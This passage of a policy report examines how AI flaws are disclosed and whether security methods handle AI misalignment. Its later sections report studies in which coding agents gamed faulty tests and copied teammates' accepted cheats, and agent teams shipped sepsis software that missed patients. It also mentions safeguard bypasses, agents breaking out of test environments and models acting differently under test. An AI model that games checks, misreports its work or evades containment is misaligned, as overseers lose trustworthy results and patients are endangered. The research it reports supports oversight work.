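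The same conflict can affect the advice an agency gives. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method NSA had helped develop for generating the random numbers used in encryption. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output, and so read messages that relied on it. In 2013 the press reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had deliberately inserted a weakness. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

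Defenders of the combined agencies reply that people who break into systems know best how to protect them, and the history of an earlier encryption standard partly supports this claim. In the 1970s NSA advised on IBM's design for the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that some unexplained tables in it hid a back door. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type and found that the tables resisted it remarkably well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known about the attack in the 1970s and had kept it secret after discussions with NSA. But NSA had also supported a short key, which made the cipher easier to break for anyone with enough computing power.

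A government can avoid the conflict by keeping its cyber agency separate from its spy agencies, as Germany and Singapore do and as the United States does with CISA. But a separate agency has to rely on the spy agencies for intelligence, and they may not share all of it.

The conflict probably matters little for most of the published AI guidance, because any security engineer can judge whether advice such as least privilege or independent logs is sound. It matters more for the classified benchmark, because NSA's director decides which models qualify and the agency might want early access to the best hacking models for its own operations. Outside researchers could study the published designs of both encryption standards and eventually discovered how NSA had influenced them, but they have no way to study the benchmark.

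## How flaws in AI systems are disclosed

An intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret, but most others who find one want it fixed. The security industry's routine for this is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. This works well for ordinary software, including most of the software around an AI model, but less well for flaws in the model itself. Some harms, such as discrimination, barely fit the process.

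### From a report to a fix

The gym booking software had an ordinary flaw that let one customer cancel another's reservation. Suppose that a researcher had found it before Andrew's agent did, and that hundreds of gyms run the software on their own servers.

The researcher looks for the vendor's security contact and privately sends the steps to reproduce the problem. The vendor confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it. If the vendor doesn't reply, or if several vendors use the same code, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which everyone involved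 keeps asking until no further action or notification is needed.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE runs with CISA's backing, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier such as CVE-2026-12345. Hundreds of vendors and coordinators, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign these identifiers. A gym's IT contractor can use the identifier to check that the flaw in a news report is the one the vendor has fixed.

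Next, an analyst scores the flaw from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The booking flaw is easy to exploit over the internet, but the attacker needs a customer account and can only change bookings, so it scores 4.3, or medium, under CVSS version 3.1. A flaw that affects none of the three properties scores zero, even if it causes other kinds of harm.

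Whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for a period, called an embargo, while the vendor writes a fix. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no fix, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. No law makes the vendor act, but the vendor knows that customers will hear about the flaw when the embargo ends. Once the fix is ready, the vendor publishes it with a description of the flaw, and customers have to install it quickly because attackers read these descriptions too.

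### Flaws that AI finds

AI models now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can fix them. Project Glasswing, a coalition of Anthropic and large technology companies, identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month, according to *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin expects about 70,000 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

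Gamblin told a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July that this growth is not a catastrophe, because only a small share of entries need urgent action. Volunteers who maintain free software were more worried, because they receive duplicates, false alarms, and machine-written reports so long that a real flaw is hard to spot. AI can also help fix flaws. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still review them.

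The most detailed new rules cover who may assign identifiers to these flaws. The CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as numbering authorities, which a CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive was "a really big change". *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for the six-month pilot, which will be followed by a review. The AI companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and tell the supplier before disclosing it publicly. They should propose a fix where they can. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority and nobody else has assigned an identifier, the AI company can assign one and publish the entry after 72 hours.

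Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. The AI companies must also minimise "avoidable zero-day exposure", the time when attackers know of a flaw that has no fix, so they should often wait longer. In October OpenAI set out its own five-stage plan for flaws found by AI. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan draws on work with the programming language PHP and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

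In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which AI companies look for flaws, software companies write fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with industry. FDD warns that companies will hesitate to contribute without legal protection, and that a store of unfixed flaws will attract spies. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the announcement leaves open how long participants may keep a flaw among themselves. In the meantime, a business outside the scheme, such as a gym, could remain exposed to a flaw that a power company inside it could already fix.

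All of these rules concern flaws that AI finds in software. They don't explain what to do about a flaw in an AI model.

### Flaws in the models themselves

A common flaw in AI models is the safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on every system it tested could be bypassed, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

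The booking flaw works every time, so the vendor can test a fix in a minute, but a bypass usually works only some of the time. Suppose a new filter cuts a bypass's success rate from 20% to 1%. The developer might reasonably call this a fix, but an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fixing a flaw in a model can also cause trouble elsewhere. The booking vendor can add a check on who owns a reservation without honest customers noticing, but a developer that trains a model to refuse more chemistry questions will probably turn away some students as well. However, a company that hosts its own model can update it for every customer at once, while the booking vendor has to wait for hundreds of gyms to update. If people have downloaded the model, its developer can't make them replace their copies.

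It isn't settled whether AI models should have CVE identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that they shouldn't. A CVE makes sense for a program that lets a model's output run commands on a server, because the program has an owner, a version number and a line of code to change, while a bypass often has only an owner. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, is more willing to use the existing system. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says her colleagues can issue identifiers and public notes so that every company using a flawed AI component hears about it.

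McIlvenny's main lesson from ordinary software is that a person who finds a flaw usually sees only one product, while a coordinator can look across all of them. This matters more for AI, because dozens of products may use the same model, and a bypass for one company's model often works on another's.

In September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*, on safeguard bypasses in AI systems. They favoured two kinds of programme for outside researchers, one that pays for reports of bypasses and one that accepts them without payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they wanted developers to define what counts as a bypass, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that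 a developer should also have mature security management before starting such a programme, because otherwise it might mishandle the reports.

The two British bodies left the hardest problems as research questions. They asked how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge a flaw's severity without knowing where the model is used. For example, a bypass that makes a model swear may be trivial in a writing assistant but serious in a children's toy. They also warned that running a disclosure programme doesn't alone make a model safer.

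### A wider scheme

The British proposals cover cases where people deliberately bypass safeguards. Other researchers want disclosure to cover any serious flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that the reporting of AI harms was ad hoc, and that machine learning flaws needed their own disclosure process, modelled on the one for software.

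*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, McIlvenny and many other researchers, turned this into three proposals. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules when they test. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

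The legal promise matters because finding a flaw in a hosted model often means breaking the developer's terms of use. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, and it has kept that policy, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). But the policy concerns security flaws, so a researcher who creates 500 accounts to test a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure it applies. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or closing the accounts.

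Much of the same group has since built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They designed it after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories of harm, so a report to one company was of little use to another.

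Their definition of a flaw is much wider than the usual security one. It covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or "other undesirable effects". They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The terms differ only in who commonly uses them: safety engineers use the first and security professionals the second.

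Someone who finds a flaw can report it through FLARE-AI by filling in as few as six fields and choosing who should receive the report. The tool can send the report to CERT/CC, whose staff can then contact the affected companies. At present this is mostly a plan. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Finders had to download reports for other organisations and send them themselves.

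Another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in 2026. The bill would have NIST add AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, which holds details of the flaws on the CVE list, and set up a federal process for reporting AI vulnerabilities with CISA.

### Complaints and recalls

Product safety regulators collect reports from people a product has harmed or frightened, and those people don't need to know what went wrong. An American driver can tell the road safety regulator that their car brakes for no reason, and the regulator publishes the complaint. If enough drivers report the same problem, the regulator's engineers investigate. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days and then repair the cars for free. The regulator can also order a recall.

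This system has already handled faults in AI. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its driving software sometimes made them roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. The fault involved no attacker and didn't occur at every junction. Tesla sent the cars new software over the internet. A bypass could be treated much the same way, as a behaviour that happens too often and calls for an update to every user.

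The US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a public database of complaints about products such as toys and heaters. It normally sends a complaint to the manufacturer within five working days and publishes it within ten more. The manufacturer can respond, but has far less time than a software vendor gets under an embargo. People need to know quickly if their heater might catch fire, and publishing the danger doesn't help anyone exploit it. No federal agency runs such a database for chatbots or hiring software. The Federal Trade Commission accepts complaints about them but doesn't publish each one.

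The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts some of these product safety methods into security law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report a vulnerability when they learn that an attacker is exploiting it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure design and free security updates, start in December 2027.

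| | Coordinated disclosure | US car recalls | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A finder reports a security flaw | Complaints, tests or the manufacturer's own findings point to a safety defect | The manufacturer learns that a malicious person is exploiting a flaw |
| First deadline | Often 45 or 90 days until publication, by custom | 5 working days to tell the regulator | 24 hours to warn the authorities |
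| What the public can see | The CVE entry and the vendor's notice | Complaints, investigations and recalls | Usually nothing from the report itself, though the manufacturer must inform affected users |
| Who can force a fix | Nobody | The regulator | National market authorities, mainly from December 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act has no separate category for AI. It covers AI programs that companies sell for people's computers, as well as phone apps, along with the remote computing they need to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

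Whether a bypass is a reportable vulnerability is debatable. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to "other persons". If criminals use a bypass to get help with fraud through a phone app, the developer might well have to report it. This duty does not apply to a biased answer that no malicious person caused.

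While the EU was still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They feared that governments would accumulate information about unfixed flaws, and that some would use it for spying.

### When governments keep a flaw

The charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process has been public since November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Participating agencies range from the Commerce Department to the CIA, and their criteria include a flaw's severity and the number of potential victims (The Washington Times, 2017). They also consider how useful the flaw is to spies and police, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if people learned that the government knew about it. If the agencies keep a flaw secret, they have to reconsider after a year.

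In 2018, Britain's GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Its staff consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much intelligence it would provide, and how likely someone else is to find it and use it against Britain. Australia and Canada have published shorter accounts of their processes.

None of these governments appears to have said publicly whether its process applies to flaws found by AI or to flaws in AI models. The American charter's coverage doesn't depend on how an agency finds a flaw, so on a plain reading it should cover one that NSA finds with an AI model. The question is practical because NSA had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by April 2026, though Axios could not establish how NSA was using it. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* later relayed a report that some of the uses were offensive.

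The charter exempts flaws that the government receives under a restrictive agreement with a private partner, and flaws that outside researchers plan to disclose promptly. These exceptions could matter more in future because a flaw that an AI company gives to Gold Eagle might fall under either. NSA's director helped to set up the clearinghouse, and the White House's announcement doesn't mention the equities process or rule out using a flaw for espionage before the fix is ready. The security company Rapid7 has called for an update to the process as part of wider reforms for AI.

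The US government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose also cannot handle thousands of them, because officials from a dozen agencies can discuss only a few at a monthly meeting. The first public count showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. The government did not reveal how many it still held.

Flaws in models fit the charter even less well, because it excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. Someone who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards does so through the ordinary text box, so an agency could argue that the exclusion applies. Suppose NSA finds a phrasing that makes a foreign ministry's AI assistant reveal confidential documents, and the same phrasing works on assistants in American hospitals. The process exists to decide whether to disclose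 such a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use, but the agency might never have to submit it.

### A bypass that works on several models

Suppose a university researcher finds a style of prompting that gets models from four companies to help with a biological weapon. Publishing it immediately would be dangerous, so she decides to tell the companies privately.

A researcher who finds a way to bypass an AI model's safeguards would probably get stuck trying to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. For bypasses involving weapons, both require a researcher to be accepted onto a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even bypasses it has already fixed, and it isn't clear whether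 a participant may warn another company. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper sent one to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he knows the reporting channels well, though he might gain from more outside testing.

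Anthropic sets looser disclosure terms for cyber bypasses of its Fable 5 model than for weapons bypasses. Anyone can report a cyber bypass without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. A cyber bypass can be at least as hard to fix as a biological one, so the stricter terms for weapons are partly a choice. There is still good reason to keep the details of a weapons bypass secret for longer, but that doesn't require keeping them from the other three companies.

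If the researcher went to CERT/CC instead, its staff could contact all four companies at once. The next problem would be rating the bypass's severity. CVSS could score it zero because it reveals no private data, alters no records and interrupts no service. Anthropic has published a separate severity scale for cyber bypasses, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it would not cover this one. The companies would also have to agree on when to end the embargo. If one fixed its model in a week and announced it, attackers would have a reason to try the other three. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) asks what a disclosure period should look like when a flaw affects every customer who connects to a model.

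A safety regulator would find the case difficult for other reasons. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no pattern of complaints. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But if every leading model has some bypass, the Commission can't do this every time one is found.

The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June is the closest thing so far to an emergency recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it was prompted by an alleged cyber bypass of Fable 5, which had launched only days earlier. In a car recall, the regulator would have had to describe the defect publicly. A similar requirement here would have let other developers check their own models for the same flaw.

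### A hiring tool that scores one group lower

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose whom to interview. Out of 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications, it selects 60 men (30%) and 40 women (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of possible discrimination.

A rejected woman can't tell from her own result whether the hiring tool is biased against women, since 140 of the men were rejected too. Finding the bias requires the results for hundreds of applicants, which only the employer and perhaps the tool's vendor have. In security, an outsider can often find a flaw by examining a copy of the program.

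Even with the numbers, she would get almost nothing from the security routine. The hiring tool has broken no security policy, so it gets no CVE identifier, and its CVSS score is zero. An embargo would do harm, because no attacker is waiting to exploit the bias and more applicants would be unfairly rejected every week it was kept secret. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw includes the bias, but FLARE-AI is meant for general-purpose AI, which may exclude specialised hiring software. Its named recipients are developers, security coordinators and incident databases, none of which can order an employer to stop using the hiring tool.

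The flaw also has no simple patch. American law forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex or race, so the vendor can't add points to women's scores. It has to find the cause, perhaps a penalty for career breaks, then change the model and measure the results again.

Safety and equality law provides for more disclosure, but it also depends on someone having the data. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

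A court can force a company to hand over its data, but the process is slow. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In May 2025 a judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies the allegations.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a recall for this kind of flaw. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, and once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider that learns its tool breaks them must correct, withdraw or disable the tool and tell the employers using it. Women the tool has already rejected would still have to bring their own claims, and the provider has no duty to tell them they might have one.

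## Whether a security framing handles misalignment better or worse

A hiring tool that scores women lower does so without exceeding its permissions, so security methods mostly miss the bias. They are much better suited to an agent that breaks out of a test environment. People arguing about whether cyber agencies should handle misalignment often have only one of these cases in mind.

### Treating the agent as untrusted

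Gekker and colleagues are among the clearest supporters of the security approach. They want security teams to plan for both outside attackers and AI agents that act against the systems they run on. The experts they consulted ranked threat models of AI "self-attacks", in which a system attacks the computers that host it, fifth for cost-effectiveness, and detailed permissions for agents third for importance. Team member Everett Smith co-founded a company that sells tools for detecting misaligned agents, so he could profit from this advice.

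The approach is attractive mainly because it works even when no one knows why an agent misbehaves. An agent with no route to the payroll records can't leak them, whether it misread an instruction, was gaming its objective or was deceiving its operator. The reason can be hard to establish. When METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in weeks afterwards, it could still say only what the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn.

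Security teams also have long experience with insiders they can't fully trust. In a bank, one clerk enters a large payment and another releases it, and many banks make traders take two weeks' leave in a row so that a colleague has a chance to notice fraud. These rules catch honest mistakes as well as theft. But they depend partly on the threat of prison, which doesn't apply to AI agents, and on the fact that two clerks seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. A company may run a thousand copies of one model, which could all make the same mistake at once.

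Another advantage is that a company can test a barrier directly by hiring people to break through it. Testing whether a model is well behaved is harder, because the model may act differently when it recognises a test. But barriers can still fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Agents acted against real outsiders in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests, even though few organisations know more about containing agents.

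Cyber agencies also respond to emergencies quickly, and governments listen to them. The Australian Signals Directorate issued advice the day after ABC News reported the gym booking. Britain's AI minister thought the NCSC's existing advice, combined with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. If he was right, some of the world's richest AI companies were not following good advice.

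Critics reply that security controls enforce the owner's policy, so they don't catch harm that the policy allows. An AI system that malfunctions while running a power grid, which worried the Center for AI Policy, may be one of the easier cases, because grid operators already limit what any single controller can do. Agents that do damage using only the access they need for their work are harder to deal with. Two studies from November 2026 measured how often this happens.

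### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to see whether they copy each other's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

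Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's submitted code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating came from an ordinary sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty file and did not get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

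In one experiment, review caught almost every cheat but didn't stop agents from cheating. A reviewing agent read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence for the bank's two-clerk rule, especially since the reviewer ran the same model as the agents that cheated. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it (34%) still cheated.

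A warning from an honest agent worked well only if it came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Cheating could carry over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a different problem in the same conversation that started with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

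Vaid's results come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran a single OpenAI model. Behavior also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy more may depend on the task.

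### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

Unlike Vaid's agents, which broke a written rule, the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) mostly kept to their assigned work, but their teams still produced dangerous software.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of cases. At $4,000 for each of them and $500 for everyone else, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

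The researchers gave this task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. On 28 patients, that means 16 or 17 more missed cases, and the instructions said a missed case was fatal. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and at most about 5 points for the remaining two.

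In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. The gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group may assume that someone else will act. According to an AI model that read the transcripts, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models and shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news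 recommender.

Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and also make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, teams with both changes caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams. On the news recommender, the remedy worked for most models but closed only part of the gap for one.

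The study treats the single agent's choice between lives and money as correct, which is debatable. It also used only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. But the comparison between teams and single agents is fair, because both ran the same models and had the same goals.

### What access limits would change

The agents in both studies used only the access their operators had given them. Least privilege alone would therefore have done little to prevent the cheating or the missed sepsis cases, though some access limits could still help.

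| Result | What access limits could do | What would still need training or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write code to fit a faulty test | Keep some tests where agents can't read them | Train agents to report a faulty test; correct the instructions that encourage cheating |
| Agents copy a teammate's cheat | Separate the agents, or remove cheats from the shared file | Decide who checks work before the system accepts it |
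| Agents cheat again on the next task | Start a fresh session for each task | Train agents so that one cheat doesn't lead to another |
| Agents ignore dangers outside their own part of the work | Little, and tight limits could make this worse | Give one agent responsibility for the whole system |
| Teams give too little weight to safety | Nothing | Write down the safety goal and test the finished product against it |

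The cheating results support a security framing more than they first appear to, because a hidden test works whatever the reason for the cheating and is a kind of access limit that security teams know well. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not evaluate that measure or check whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop them spreading. Separating the agents would stop most copying, but also stop them building on each other's honest work, which is the usual reason for running a team of agents.

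The sepsis results are much less favourable to a security framing. The programmers shared one workspace and could technically change each other's files, so the safety lead mainly gained more authority rather than more access. A company that strictly applied least privilege would confine each programmer to its own files and leave nobody able to repair the whole program. It could make an exception for the safety lead, but that agent would then be an attractive target for an attacker. Security and safety conflict here, and the company would have to decide which risk worried it more.

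Few incident procedures would have caught the problem either. The missed sepsis cases would not have counted as a control incident under the October guidance, because no agent breached a limit that its operator had set.

Singhal objects that when a failure is blamed on the model, developers change the model or add a safeguard without recording whose decisions led to the failure. In Vaid's experiments, a person wrote the sentence about accepting code that passed the visible tests. A security team could block every cheating agent and leave that sentence in place. Good incident investigators would look further, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend CAST, the method for finding an accident's causes, to make them do so. Containment also gives a developer time to investigate and retrain. Researchers are studying how to contain models on the assumption that their training has failed, which may be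 sensible while nobody knows how to train them reliably.

Even so, few security priorities concern training. Of the ten priorities that experts rated most important in Gekker and colleagues' study, only one mentions unaligned actions, and it proposes blocking them with provable security mechanisms. That is reasonable for a security agenda, but a government that adopted it would also need others to work on why the actions occur.

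Critics also say that security depends on limits that somebody thought to write. Singhal argues that no policy written in advance can cover every situation, and that each new safeguard complicates a system and can create new ways for it to fail. The standard security answer is to forbid everything except a short list of permitted actions, so that nobody has to foresee each bad one. This works well for network access but less well for an agent that writes software, since the same permission lets it write honest or dishonest programs. In Vaid's experiments, somebody had foreseen the problem and written a rule against it, but the agents broke the rule because nothing enforced it.

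Slow harms are hard to notice under either approach. At the clinic described earlier, the nurses' declining attention led to eight more missed messages a year. The clinic could set an alarm for such an increase, but it would first have to decide to count missed messages. Even then, with less than one extra missed message a month, it might need most of a year to be sure of the increase.

### When a developer's restrictions become the threat

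A security framing can also lead a government to treat a developer's safety restrictions as the danger. From the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly about misalignment. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that, if used for surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

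On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo warning that Claude could contain hidden biases or back doors, that it could "drift", and that Anthropic could alter it during a military operation. Hidden biases and unpredictable behaviour are real problems with AI models, but the memo presented them as dangers from a "hostile party", meaning Anthropic.

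The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed. One law lets it exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the company did not meet this law's definition of a risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon runs a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

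The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law.

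In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

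Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) gives the best defence of the designation. Thayer, who supported the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, the supplier can be a risk without intending sabotage.

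The argument has some force. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called the company in real time, an arrangement poorly suited to military operations. Lawfare also accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability, though it found serious legal problems with the designation. But as Anthropic's lawyer argued, the Pentagon could have avoided the risk by buying a different model (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

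The designation did nothing to reduce misalignment. A model from another company may be just as likely to choose the wrong target, and its developer now has a reason not to disclose that risk. Product safety law usually encourages disclosure. For example, a manufacturer that knows its ladder will collapse under 150 kilograms has to warn buyers, and may have to pay compensation if it doesn't.

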